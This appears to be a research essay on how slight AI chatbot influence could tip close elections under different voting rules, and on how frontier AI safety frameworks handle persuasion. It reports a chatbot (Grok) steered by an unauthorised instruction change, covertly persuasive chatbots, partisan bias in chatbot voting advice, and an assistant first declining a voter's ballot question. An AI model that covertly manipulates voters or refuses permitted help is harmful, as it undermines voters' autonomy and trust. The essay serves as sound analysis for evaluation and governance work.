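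The estimates have some predictive value. According to the equation that Kayser and Lindstädt fitted to later results, parties with an estimated 50% chance of losing first place lost it about 43% of the time. Parties with an estimated 5% chance lost it about 14% of the time, so the estimates were too low for parties that seemed safe.

However, first place is often the wrong cutoff, because the largest party can still end up out of power. The largest party supplied the prime minister after 82% of the elections in their data, but Sweden's Social Democrats went into opposition in 2022 and returned to power in 2026 despite being the largest party throughout. A more recent paper, *General approach to measuring electoral competitiveness for parties and governments*, instead measures how uncertain it is which coalition, party or candidate will hold power after the next election.

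A high chance of losing power also doesn't mean that a small shift would matter. As in the level races described earlier, the chance can be even because the forecast is uncertain rather than because the result is likely to be close.

### How often results fall near a cutoff

The table gives a rough idea of how often national results finish within a given distance of a cutoff, which these measures don't show. It uses series of results from single countries, with few or no elections missing. For each limit, it counts the elections in which the gap between two candidates, or between a party and the threshold, was smaller than that limit.

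| Cutoff | Elections | Within 0.1 points | Within 0.5 points | Within 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honduran president, first against second, 2001–2025 (without 2009) | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| US president, lead in the state that completed the majority of electors, 2000–2024 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| French president, second against third in round one, 1965–2022 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| French president, runoff, 1965–2022 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
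| German parliament, a party without an exemption near 5%, 2013–2025 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The two results within 0.1 points are Florida in 2000, which George W. Bush won by 537 votes, and BSW's failure to reach the German threshold in 2025. The table probably overstates how common such results are, because each series of elections is short and most of the countries are discussed here because they had a famously close result. The table also treats a gap between two candidates as equal to a gap of the same size below a threshold, although closing the first takes about half as many vote switches.

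The forecasts used earlier give a level two-candidate race, with a standard deviation of 6 points, about a 1% chance of ending with a margin under 0.1 points, 7% under 0.5 and 13% under 1. For a party expected to finish exactly on the threshold, with a standard deviation of 1 point, the chances of finishing within those distances of the threshold are 8%, 38% and 68%. Many elections have no party that close to a threshold, and many presidential races aren't level.

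### Frequent small changes and rare large ones

If two parties compete for 100 seats, under any of these rules a party with no votes gets no seats and a party with all the votes gets all 100. The rules differ in how many seats a party gains as its vote share rises between those two points. Under proportional representation, it gains about one seat for each percentage point of the vote. If the party with more votes takes everything, as in a presidential election, it gains all 100 seats at once when its share passes 50%.

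Suppose a party is competing for 100 seats and every vote share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. An extra 0.1 percentage points of the vote then has a 10% chance of winning the party one more seat under proportional representation, and a 0.1% chance of winning it all 100 seats under winner-take-all. The average gain is 0.1 seats under both rules. Adding a 5% threshold to proportional representation doesn't change the average, because the party still wins its first five seats, but all at once when it reaches 5%.

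The gain varies much more around that average when the winner takes everything, with a standard deviation of 3.2 seats, compared with 0.3 seats under proportional representation. The same small shift causes frequent small changes under proportional representation, but rare and large ones when the winner takes everything.

Real vote shares aren't spread evenly, so the average gain in seats differs between the rules in practice. If a national race is expected to be tied and the margin has a standard deviation of 6 points, switching 0.1% of voters has a 1.3% chance of changing who wins all 100 seats. The average gain is therefore 1.3 seats, 13 times the 0.1 seats gained under a proportional rule. If one side is expected to win by 20 points, the same switch gains the other side only about 0.005 seats on average, a twentieth of the proportional gain.

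Parliaments elected by plurality in many districts usually fall between these extremes. Linzer (2012) developed a way to estimate a party's swing ratio, the percentage change in its seats for a 1% change in its votes. The ratio depends on the voting rule, the number of parties and where their supporters live. Kayser and Lindstädt treat it as 1 in proportional systems, and found values close to that for the main parties in Spain and Austria. Under the cube law it is about 3 when two parties are level, so an extra 0.1% of the vote gains a party an average of 0.3 seats out of 100. The same extra vote gains about 0.25 seats for a small party expected to finish on a 5% threshold, if its vote share has a standard deviation of 1 point.

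Whether rare large changes are worse depends on how much each seat matters. If every seat mattered equally, a 1% chance of losing 100 seats would be as bad as losing one seat for certain. But one seat rarely matters in a parliament with a comfortable majority, so most of the small changes under proportional representation do little harm. Losing the presidency does more harm, but the chance of it is only 1.3% in each evenly matched election. A country that held such an election every four years would wait about 300 years on average to see it happen. Somebody who caused the same 0.1% switch in 75 such elections around the world would change about one result on average.

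### Random errors and a push in one direction

Noise stability measures how well a voting rule withstands mistakes, such as a voter marking the wrong box or an official misreading a ballot. It is based on the chance that the result stays the same when random errors change some of the votes. *Interactions of Computational Complexity Theory and Mathematics* (2017) points out that the most stable rule is a dictatorship, because only an error on the dictator's ballot can change the result.

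A fairer comparison leaves out rules that give any one person much power. *Robust Optimality of Gaussian Noise Stability* (2012) defines a voter's influence as the probability that changing their vote changes the result. Mossel, O'Donnell and Oleszkiewicz proved in *Noise stability of functions with low influences* (2010) that when every voter has little influence and two candidates have equal chances, no rule can be much more stable than majority rule.

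*Noise Stability of Ranked Choice Voting* (2022) gives the formula for majority rule in a large electorate:

chance of the same winner = ½ + (1/π) × arcsin ρ

Here ρ is 1 minus twice the share of votes that flip. If 0.1% flip at random, the chance of a different winner is 2%. It is that high because the formula assumes the coin-toss model described earlier, in which nearly every election is almost tied. Dividing the country into many large districts raises the chance to 9%, because the formula then applies twice, first within each district and then to the majority of districts.

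None of this helps against persuasion that favours one side. Suppose a candidate leads by 1,000 votes among a million voters, and 1,000 voters chosen at random mark the wrong name. Most of the errors cancel out, so the lead typically changes by about 60 votes. If those 1,000 voters had all switched from the leader to the rival, the lead would have changed by 2,000 votes and the rival would have won by 1,000.

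The difference between random and one-sided vote changes grows with the electorate. In the coin-toss model, flipping 0.1% of votes at random changes the winner 2% of the time in any large electorate. If the same share of voters all switch from one candidate to the other, the winner changes in about 8% of elections with 10,000 voters and 48% of elections with a million. Majority rule responds more strongly than any other rule to a small, equal push on every voter in this model, because the winner depends only on which side has more votes. A rule that didn't respond to such a push wouldn't respond to a genuine change in public opinion either.

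For three or more candidates, the corresponding claim is the Plurality is Stablest conjecture. *Sharp Hardness for MAX-3-CUT and Quantum MAX-CUT* (Heilman, 2026) proved it for three candidates with equal chances of winning, when ρ is between −0.5 and 0.4. At ρ = 0.4, random errors change 40% of the ballots, so the proof doesn't cover the small error rates of ordinary elections. The related geometric conjecture was still open for four or more candidates in October 2026, according to *On the Propeller Conjecture* (Heilman, 2026). Even a complete proof would concern random errors, so it would guarantee no more resistance to one-sided persuasion than the theorem about majority rule does.

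### The rules side by side

A campaign can aim a small effect at a cutoff only if it can tell in advance where the cutoff will be. Lachat, Blais and Lago argue in *Expectations, Competitiveness and Institutions* that predicting the cutoff gets harder as districts elect more members, because the gap between winners and losers shrinks and voters find it harder to tell who is out of the running. Electoral thresholds are an exception because they are known in advance, but polls are rarely precise enough to show which party will finish within a tenth of a point of one.

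The next table shows the effect of 0.1% of voters switching to the candidate or party a campaign supports. The chances are for contests that forecasters expect to be level, so they are close to the most such a switch could achieve. The assumed standard deviations are 6 points for the margin in a presidential race or runoff, 4 points for the gap between candidates competing to stay in the count or reach a runoff, and 1 point for the vote share of a party on a threshold. The parliaments have 150 seats.

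| Rule | Decisive cutoffs | Effect of a 0.1-point shift | Size of the prize | How predictable the cutoff is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality, one office | First against second | 1.3 points on the chance of winning | The whole office | Good with two main candidates, poor if voters don't know who can win |
| Plurality, many districts | First against second in each district, and a majority of seats | About 0.45 of a seat on average | Usually one seat, occasionally the government | Marginal districts are roughly known, but not which will decide the majority |
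| Two-round system | A first-round majority, second against third, and the runoff | 2 points on the chance of reaching the runoff, 1.3 on the chance of winning it | A place in the runoff, or the office | Poor for second place in a crowded field such as Peru's in 2026, good for the runoff |
| Ranked ballots | Each elimination and the final pair | Up to 2 points on the chance of surviving an elimination | The seat or office | Poor, because it depends on later preferences as well as first choices |
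| Proportional, little or no threshold | The last seat, a coalition majority and sometimes first place | 0.15 of a seat on average | Usually one seat, more if two blocs are level | Poor for the last seat, better for level blocs |
| Proportional, 5% threshold | The same cutoffs, and 5% for each small party | 4 points on a small party's chance of entering | Seven or eight seats, and sometimes the majority, as in Germany in 2025 | The line is known, but not which party will finish beside it |

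## Who could use a small effect

A shift of 0.1% of voters could come from a campaign, a foreign government, a company that changes how its chatbot talks about politics, or a chatbot that leans towards one party without anyone intending it. Campaigns and governments have to find voters and guess where the cutoff will fall. A popular chatbot already reaches voters in every district, so any lean in its answers is present in the close districts too.

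### How people use chatbots for politics

Politics is a small part of what people discuss with chatbots, but it grows near an election. Anthropic's September 2026 figures come from a random sample of 250,000 American conversations with Claude, of which 0.51% concerned elections or voting. The figure for voting recommendations was 0.01%, but EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026) notes that this is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, so the true share was probably lower. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* found that politics made up about half a percent of conversations in April and May, and that 3% of those political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. In eight states with May primaries, the political share rose by about 20% compared with states that voted later.

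Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5% of American conversations with Claude on Election Day were about elections or voting, ten times the September share. Most people wanted information, but they were much more likely to ask for help deciding in judicial races and on ballot measures. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Los Angeles voter who photographed a ballot with dozens of local contests and asked Claude whom to vote for. Claude at first declined to answer.

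A chatbot's answer could matter most in this kind of contest, because voters often have no party label to guide them and the effect of advice given on Election Day has no time to fade.

The share of conversations about candidates understates the share of users who ask about them. If each user has 200 conversations in the weeks before an election, and one user in five asks once about a candidate, those questions make up only 0.1% of all conversations. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 21% of American adults said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, which is a much broader category than asking for a recommendation. In a Dutch survey reported by the University of Amsterdam (2025), 17.2% of people aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to ask AI for voting advice, compared with 5.9% of those aged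 55 and over.

The next table compares the four possible sources of a small shift.

| Source | Reach | Direction | Knowledge of the cutoff | Chance of detection | Where it would matter most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign with an open chatbot | Voters who agree to talk | Towards one candidate, with rivals pushing back | The best of the four, from polls and past results | Near certain | Marginal districts, runoffs, primaries and ballot measures |
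| Foreign state | Hard to measure, and easy to overstate | For or against one side, sometimes only against trust in the election | Public polls, sometimes local allies | Often high, but sometimes only after the vote | Crowded first rounds and parties near a threshold |
| Company steering its chatbot | All its users, though few may raise the subject | One side everywhere | None needed | High for crude changes, lower for subtle ones | A national count between two level candidates or blocs |
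| Unintended bias | Users who ask about parties or candidates | Often the same for users with similar views | None | High if somebody tests for it | Multiparty elections, especially with a threshold, and little-known local contests |

### Campaigns and their chatbots

American campaigns used AI to exchange text messages with voters before the 2026 midterms. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that these systems can hold thousands of conversations in a day, record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds. One candidate who used them, despite describing himself as "personally pretty against AI", was a Democrat running in a safe Republican seat in West Virginia.

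A campaign knows more about the likely cutoff than the other three do. It has polls, past results and lists of voters, and it can put its effort into marginal districts. A runoff suits it particularly well, because everybody knows who the two finalists are. But it has to find each voter and pay for each conversation, and its opponents can buy the same technology.

The public may also dislike persuasion by chatbot. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, gave 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain a description of a planned contact from a political organisation. They varied whether the contact would inform or persuade, and whether a person or a chatbot would make it. People in both countries judged persuasion more harshly than information. They also found contact by a chatbot less acceptable than contact by a person and more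 threatening to their freedom to form opinions, and they trusted the organisation behind it less.

Those answers concern a hypothetical contact. People also often say they dislike negative advertising, but campaigns still use it. The penalty for using AI appeared on five of the six measures but not on willingness to take part, so a campaign could lose some goodwill without losing many conversations.

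### Foreign states

Governments tried to influence other countries' elections long before chatbots existed. In *When the Great Power Gets a Vote* (2016), the political scientist Dov Levin found that the United States or the Soviet Union (later Russia) intervened in about one in nine competitive national elections between 1946 and 2000. He also found that an intervention raised the vote share of the side it helped by about 3 percentage points on average, and that open interventions worked better than secret ones.

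Three points would be a very large effect. If they all came from the main rival in the level race described earlier, they would raise a candidate's chance of winning from 50% to 84%. A switch of 0.1% would raise it to 51.3%.

There are good reasons not to apply Levin's average to AI. Many of his interventions combined persuasion with money, threats or promises of aid. Before Italy's 1948 election, for example, the United States secretly funded the Christian Democrats and openly warned that a Communist victory would end American aid. A chatbot cannot credibly make that kind of threat. Levin's evidence is also observational. Great powers chose where to intervene, and parties that feared losing had more reason to accept help, so even careful statistical controls may not separate the effect of the help from the circumstances that led to it. His data also omit any secret interventions that remain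 undiscovered.

Eady and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, linked survey answers from the 2016 American election to the campaign posts respondents could have seen in their feeds. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. One percent of users accounted for 70% of exposures, and exposure was concentrated among strong Republicans. The campaign used posts rather than conversations, and the study was too small to rule out a shift of a tenth of a point.

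In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) argue that people have overestimated generative AI's influence on election outcomes, and that traditional sources of influence overshadowed it in 2024. This is a good argument against predictions of huge effects, but it provides little evidence about shifts too small to see in a national result.

Unlike most campaigns, a foreign state may want to discredit an election more than it wants a particular winner. Exposure of its interference can then help it. It also has less need to find a decisive cutoff if a dispute over the result, like the one over Romania's annulled election, would satisfy it.

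### A company that steers its own chatbot

In May 2025, as Velez and colleagues recount, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Its developer, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. If xAI's account is correct, an employee or intruder with the right access could steer a chatbot without the company's approval and reach as many users as the company can.

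Grok's users noticed because the subject had nothing to do with their questions. A company that wanted to avoid being noticed would have to wait for suitable conversations, which were rare in Velez and colleagues' experiment. The researchers conclude that meaningful persuasion would require a company to act openly, which is easier to regulate and more likely to drive away customers.

That conclusion depends on what counts as meaningful. Suppose a fifth of voters use one company's chatbot. This is plausible where one product is popular, since about half of American adults use chatbots, according to a Pew survey cited in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). The experiment's chatbot argued against each user's view and changed the hypothetical votes of about 1% of users. A company that favoured one candidate could convert only users who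 didn't already support that candidate. If they are half of its users, the company would switch the votes of 1% of a tenth of voters, or 0.1% of all voters.

The calculation generously assumes that people are as easy to sway on a candidate as on basic income, and the experiment's confidence interval for votes includes zero. But the upper end of that interval would correspond to 0.37% of the electorate, so the experiment doesn't show that covert steering is harmless in a close election.

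A chatbot provider's bias can reach close districts that a campaign would not know to target. No campaign could have known which three districts would cost Mark Carney's Liberals their majority in Canada in 2025, but a pro-Liberal lean in a chatbot used across the country would have been present in all three. In an average district, 0.1% of voters is about 55 people. That is more than the Liberals needed in any of the three, though one of them, Nunavut, has far fewer voters than average.

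Most of the provider's effect would still fall in safe districts, but by the estimates used earlier, a uniform switch of 0.1% would gain a party about one seat in a parliament the size of Canada's. A campaign that pays at least $48 a vote has reason to target close districts rather than spend money in safe ones. A provider can persuade users in safe districts at almost no extra cost, so it doesn't need to know where the close contests are.

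The same chatbot also operates in many countries and through many elections. A 0.1% switch would change, on average, only one result in dozens of evenly matched races. Few campaigns or governments could influence votes in that many races, but a chatbot with an uncorrected lean would. It would also push in the same direction each time if it consistently favoured the left or the right, the incumbent or the better-known party.

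### Bias that nobody intended

Voting advice differs from covert steering because the user raises the subject. Velez and colleagues tested something close to this before their main experiment, when they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot secretly instructed to present it favourably. The instruction moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the later effect on basic income, and 0.101 remained after three weeks. An unintended slant in an answer about parties might work similarly, although opinions of parties are probably firmer.

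Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, compared four chatbots with StemWijzer and Kieskompas, two established websites that match people's views to parties. Its press release, *AP warns* (2025), reports that Geert Wilders's PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA came first in more than 56% of cases, and in over 80% for one chatbot. According to the University of Amsterdam, other parties barely appeared, and some barely appeared even when the user's positions matched theirs perfectly.

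The authority didn't think the companies had planned this. It called the failings "a consequence of the way AI chatbots operate", according to TRT World's *AI chatbots ‘unreliable and biased’ in election guidance, says Dutch watchdog*.

D66, one of the parties that chatbots rarely recommended, finished first, so chatbot advice clearly didn't dominate the election. But D66 led the PVV by only about 0.3 points. Suppose 5% of voters asked a chatbot and a tenth of those changed their vote to match its answer. Without the advice, they would have voted like everyone else. Suppose also that 30% of the answers named the PVV, the share reported in *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (Dutch News, 2025), and that none named D66. The advice would then have cut D66's lead by 0.15 points, about half the actual margin. Even if the PVV had finished first, though, it probably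 couldn't have found coalition partners.

According to Dutch News, the chatbots tended to recommend the PVV to right-wing users and GroenLinks-PvdA to left-wing users. Such a bias moves votes mainly within each camp, which matters little under the low Dutch threshold. Where the threshold is 5%, a chatbot that recommended the largest left-wing party to left-wing users could push a smaller ally below the threshold and deprive the left of its majority. Meretz's narrow miss in Israel suggests that this might not require many people to follow such advice.

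Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, found a similar concentration in Japan. During the 2026 election for the lower house, they sent five models made by OpenAI, Google and xAI 36,300 queries from invented voters about the proportional ballot, which had eleven parties. When the voter expressed a left-wing view on an issue such as the constitution or defence spending, all five models tended to recommend the Communist Party, although two other parties held equally left-wing positions on several of these issues. When the voter opposed a constitutional amendment, the Communist Party's chance of being recommended rose by 37 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

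The models didn't favour the left in general. When the invented voters gave no opinions, three of the five models most often recommended the governing Liberal Democrats, and the other two usually declined to choose. Miyazaki and Hall blame the sources available to the models. The Communist Party lets AI access its website and newspaper, while major Japanese news organisations block AI access. The models also often wrongly treated the party's newspaper as independent journalism.

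That explanation fits the pattern, but the researchers couldn't randomly open and close websites to test it. Their invented voters also stated only one policy view at a time, and a real user who described several might get more varied recommendations. Even so, a later test of four stronger models, including one from Anthropic, found the same pattern. A voter who compared answers from two companies' models could therefore take matching answers as confirmation when both models had inherited the same bias.

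### What holds a small effect back

Users offer some protection, since some participants in Velez and colleagues' experiment noticed the covert persuasion. But users see only their own conversations, and a left-wing voter in Japan who gets a recommendation for a left-wing party has little reason to suspect that the AI favors that party over other left-wing parties.

Auditors can find patterns that individual users can't, because they can send the same question from thousands of invented voters. The Dutch and Japanese tests needed no cooperation from the companies. They also avoided the main difficulty of election research, detecting a tiny change in votes, because they measured a chatbot's answers instead. But these tests can't show how many people would follow the advice, and they are better at finding a party that comes up too often than a subtle difference in which facts a chatbot mentions.

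Companies also run their own tests. Anthropic describes using 600 prompts, half of them harmful requests, to check how Claude handles elections, and OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) lists monitoring for political bias among its safeguards. Such tests can catch mistakes and customer misuse. They are less reassuring if a company steers its chatbot on purpose, because that company decides what to test and publish.

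Refusing to give voting advice would remove the most direct way for a chatbot to influence votes. A member of the Dutch authority told Euronews (2025) that chatbots should decline to give such advice, as they do with some dangerous requests. This would disadvantage people who want help with long ballots and little-known candidates. A chatbot that refused to name a party could also still give a slanted summary of the parties' policies.

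Not knowing the margin discourages people who have to pay to shift votes, because a small shift will probably change nothing. In a crowded field, they may also hurt their own side, as Keiko Fujimori could have done in Peru. This uncertainty doesn't protect against unintended bias, because that bias doesn't depend on anyone's plan.

### Opposition with more than two candidates

When two equally persuasive campaigns compete in a two-candidate race, each wins back about as many votes as it loses. If there is a third candidate, the same campaigns can still change the result even when their effects on each other cancel out.

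Suppose A has 36% of the vote, B has 32.1% and C has 31.9%. A and B attack each other, and each persuades 0.2% of the electorate to abandon the other. If half of those voters go to C and the rest go to the candidate who persuaded them, A ends with 35.9%, B with 32.0% and C with 32.1%. The gap between A and B hasn't changed, but C is now second and would take B's place in a runoff without having campaigned.

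Experiments have found this kind of spillover. Galasso, Nannicini and Nunnari (2023), in *Positive Spillovers from Negative Campaigning*, ran a field experiment during an Italian mayoral election and a survey experiment with invented candidates. In both, one candidate's negative message about another helped a third. In the survey experiment, it hurt the attacker but not the target. One town and one fictional contest aren't enough to show how large such effects usually are, but campaigners seem to expect them. Gandhi, Iorio and Urban (2016), in *Negative Advertising and Political Competition*, found that two-candidate American primaries were about twice as likely to have negative advertising as those with more candidates.

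Positive messages hurt the bystander instead. If A and B each promote themselves and each win 0.2% of the electorate, half from each other and half from C, then C loses 0.2 points and the gap between A and B again stays the same. The effects therefore cancel out only if every serious candidate has a campaign of similar strength, which is less likely with ten candidates than with two.

More candidates also weaken the incentive to respond. If a chatbot's bias gives one party an extra 0.1 points, taken equally from ten others, each of them loses 0.01 points. None would notice that loss in its polls, and any party that funded an audit or a counter-campaign would pay for it alone while the other nine shared the benefit. In a two-party race, the only rival loses the whole 0.1 points and has a much stronger reason to look for the cause.

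## What capability thresholds for persuasion should measure

A capability threshold is the level of a model's measured ability at which a developer or regulator requires extra safeguards. Most existing thresholds concern abilities that could help someone build a biological weapon or attack computer networks. Several AI companies and regulators have also considered persuasion, but none of their published rules accounts for how close elections are or how votes are counted.

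### The rules in force

Until April 2025, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside weapons and cyberattacks. It rated its o1 model a medium risk, mainly because readers judged the model's messages persuasive. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* criticises this method because such judgments rarely match how much a message changes people's minds.

OpenAI dropped persuasion from the abilities it tracks in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The company now tracks an ability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI decided that persuasion didn't meet these criteria and that many of its risks needed society-wide solutions. The company instead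 relies on rules for how its models behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected to the change.

The definition of severe harm almost excludes election persuasion, because a change of government has no death toll and no agreed monetary value. The other criteria are more debatable. Voters can replace a government at the next election, but they can't get back the years in between, and courts rarely annul a result as Romania's did. One company's ability to influence AI answers in every district at once is also arguably new.

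OpenAI brought back harmful manipulation as a risk category in May 2026, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and EU law. The category includes election interference. But OpenAI set three risk tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and none for manipulation. It calls its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. When OpenAI (2026) announced the new document, it said the Preparedness Framework remains the basis of its policy. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company was revising that framework, but the reason was cybersecurity.

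Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and the change is likely to cause severe harm beyond what would happen without generative AI. Google DeepMind calls this threshold exploratory.

The word "substantially" seems to exclude small effects. A chatbot that changed the votes of 1% of its users probably wouldn't count, even if it had enough users to decide a close election. Google DeepMind considers how widely a model is deployed, but mainly when judging whether safeguards are good enough for a model that has already reached the level. Wide deployment can therefore make a flagged model look riskier, but it isn't an explicit reason to flag one.

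*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's test, which consisted of nine studies on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100, then either chatted with Gemini 3 Pro or read cards that also favoured one side. Afterwards they rated their belief again and decided whether to act on it; one task involved money. Because the comparison group also read one-sided information, the test measures AI's advantage over written arguments, which is smaller than its whole effect.

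Akbulut and colleagues found significant differences between countries and subjects, and models that used manipulative tactics more often weren't consistently more successful. King (2026) cautions in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that behaviour in these controlled studies doesn't necessarily predict behaviour elsewhere. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says Gemini 3 Pro was more manipulative than the non-AI baseline but not significantly more than earlier models, and didn't reach the level that would trigger a closer review. Google DeepMind itself judges whether a model has reached that level, and *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research organisation GovAI, criticises the framework for its limited external accountability.

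Anthropic left persuasion out of the commitments in its 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy because it thought the ability wasn't yet understood well enough. In a study that year, it measured changes of opinion by asking people how much they agreed with a claim before and after they read an argument. It later used 600 prompts to test how Claude handles elections, but that test measured the model's answers, not their effect on voters.

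The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. It refers to influence on large populations, so reach matters, but it sets no number of people or votes. Akbulut and colleagues note that the Act itself prohibits manipulative techniques only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. That standard is hard to apply to a slightly slanted answer about a political party, which may do no measurable harm to the person who reads it.

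In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Shanghai AI Lab (2025) tested 18 models and sorted them into green, yellow and red zones. It measured persuasion by how far a model shifted the opinions of people, or of other AI models, in a dialogue. Most models landed in the yellow zone, which calls for stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. This is consistent with Google DeepMind's result, because the yellow line is an early warning and Google DeepMind's level requires severe harm. The lab's method also considers where a model is deployed, so it could account for reach, but the persuasion score measures only the shift in opinion.

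### What a trial can detect

Any threshold that depends on small changes in votes has a measurement problem. Suppose researchers compare people who talked to a chatbot with people who didn't, and ask both groups a yes-or-no question about their vote. The number of people they need is approximately:

people per group = 2 × p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ effect²

Here *p* is the share who would vote yes, and the effect is a proportion, so one percentage point is 0.01. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance test, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size. If the vote is evenly split, detecting an effect of 1 point takes about 39,000 people per group. Detecting an effect of 0.1 points takes about 3.9 million per group, because an effect a tenth as large needs a hundred times as many people.

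Researchers can reduce these sample sizes by asking people beforehand how they intend to vote. If the answers explain 90% of the variation in the final votes, the study needs only a tenth as many people, or 3,900 per group for a 1-point effect and 390,000 for a 0.1-point effect. With two evenly matched candidates, about 97% of people would have to vote as they said. That much consistency is realistic when researchers ask twice within ten minutes, but less so when people vote weeks later. In Le Pennec and Pons's surveys, 88% of people interviewed the day before an election voted as they had said, compared with 71% of those interviewed 60 days before. In a two-candidate race, consistency at those rates would reduce the required sample by about 58% and 18%.

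The eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of 1 point, with a standard error of 1.36 points, based on 2,566 people. A study with that standard error has 80% power only for effects of at least 3.8 points. To reach the same power with the same design, the experiment would have needed about 37,000 people for an effect of 1 point and 3.7 million for an effect of 0.1 points.

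The required size also depends on the chatbot's reach. The next table shows the size needed to detect an effect large enough to switch 0.1% of all voters, if none of it fades before the election.

| Share of voters reached | Effect on those reached | People needed per group | If prior intention explains 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5 points | 1,600 | 160 |
| 10% | 1 point | 39,000 | 3,900 |
| 50% | 0.2 points | 980,000 | 98,000 |

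An ordinary-sized experiment could show that a little-used campaign chatbot is unlikely to shift the vote by a tenth of a point. Showing the same for an assistant that half the electorate uses would require a trial larger than any of the persuasion experiments described earlier. An effect of this size is therefore hardest to rule out for the most widely used products.

The same caution applies to Google DeepMind's finding of no significant increase over earlier models. If Akbulut and colleagues' participants had been split evenly across nine studies with three groups each, every group would have had about 370 people. With a standard deviation of 25 scale points, a comparison of two such groups would have 80% power to detect a difference only if it were about 5 points or more, or somewhat less after adjusting for participants' earlier answers. Such a comparison can detect the substantial changes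 in belief that the company's threshold concerns, but it can't rule out smaller effects that could decide a close election.

### One effect in three kinds of election

The chatbot in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* raised support for a policy by about 5 points, measured about a month after the conversation. If a model had the same lasting effect on votes and nobody argued the other side, the net vote shift would be 5 points multiplied by the share of voters it reached.

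The low-reach case uses the 0.9% response to the paid Meta advertisement described earlier and would switch 0.044% of voters. A middle reach of 5% would switch 0.25%, and a high reach of 20% would switch 1%. The table compares these shifts with real results, on the generous assumption that every switched vote comes from the rival whose loss helps most.

| Election and cutoff | Voters who had to switch | Low reach (0.044%) | Middle reach (0.25%) | High reach (1%) |
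|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality: Honduras 2025 | 0.37% | No change | No change | Different president |
| Plurality: Honduras 2021 | 7.1% | No change | No change | No change |
| Runoff: Peru 2026 | 0.13% | No change | Different president | Different president |
| Runoff: Portugal 2026 | 16.7% | No change | No change | No change |
| Proportional: Germany 2025, BSW's entry | 0.02% | Coalition loses its majority | Coalition loses its majority | Coalition loses its majority |
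| Proportional: Germany 2025, without BSW's entry | 1.7% | No change | No change | No change |

A test of the model's persuasiveness would measure the same 5-point effect in all 18 cases, but whether the outcome changes depends on reach, the margin and, in Germany, which party the model promotes.

The table also depends on how well a survey effect carries over to real life. If only 14% of it carried over, as experts guessed for video advertisements, the three shifts would be 0.006%, 0.035% and 0.14%. Only three of the 18 cases would then have a different outcome, compared with six in the table. High reach is also hard to achieve with this kind of conversation. A campaign would have to persuade a fifth of all voters to talk to its chatbot, and a company whose assistant openly argued for a candidate would face complaints.

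All these results are known in hindsight, so before an election the same shifts are better expressed as changes in the chance of winning. Under the forecasts in the earlier comparison of voting rules, low, middle and high reach would raise a candidate's chance of winning an evenly matched plurality race or runoff by about 0.6, 3 and 13 percentage points. They would raise the chance of taking second place in an evenly matched first-round contest by about 0.9, 5 and 19 points. For a party expected to finish exactly on a threshold, they would raise the chance of reaching it by about 2, 10 and 34 points.

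### What a threshold could measure

The simplest threshold is a limit on the effect per conversation. Developers can measure this effect before release, compare models, and repeat the test when a model changes. But the three-minute video of a teacher described earlier raised support for a policy by about 13 points, so it would have exceeded a limit of 10. The result also depends heavily on the instructions a model receives. In Hackenburg and colleagues' British experiments, telling models to supply facts raised their effect from 8.3 scale points to 10.6, so a developer who tested only one set of instructions could underestimate how persuasive a model can be. OpenAI treats any single test of a model as a lower bound on what people might get it to do, which is also a sensible rule for persuasion tests.

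A threshold on effect per conversation would also miss a chatbot that is not unusually persuasive but has a consistent political lean and hundreds of millions of users. A threshold on estimated net votes would in principle catch it. Developers know how many people use their products in each country and how often those people discuss politics, which outside researchers can only estimate. Developers could combine those figures with a measured effect and update the result as use grows. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework offers some precedent, since it already requires a new review when a model's deployment conditions change significantly.

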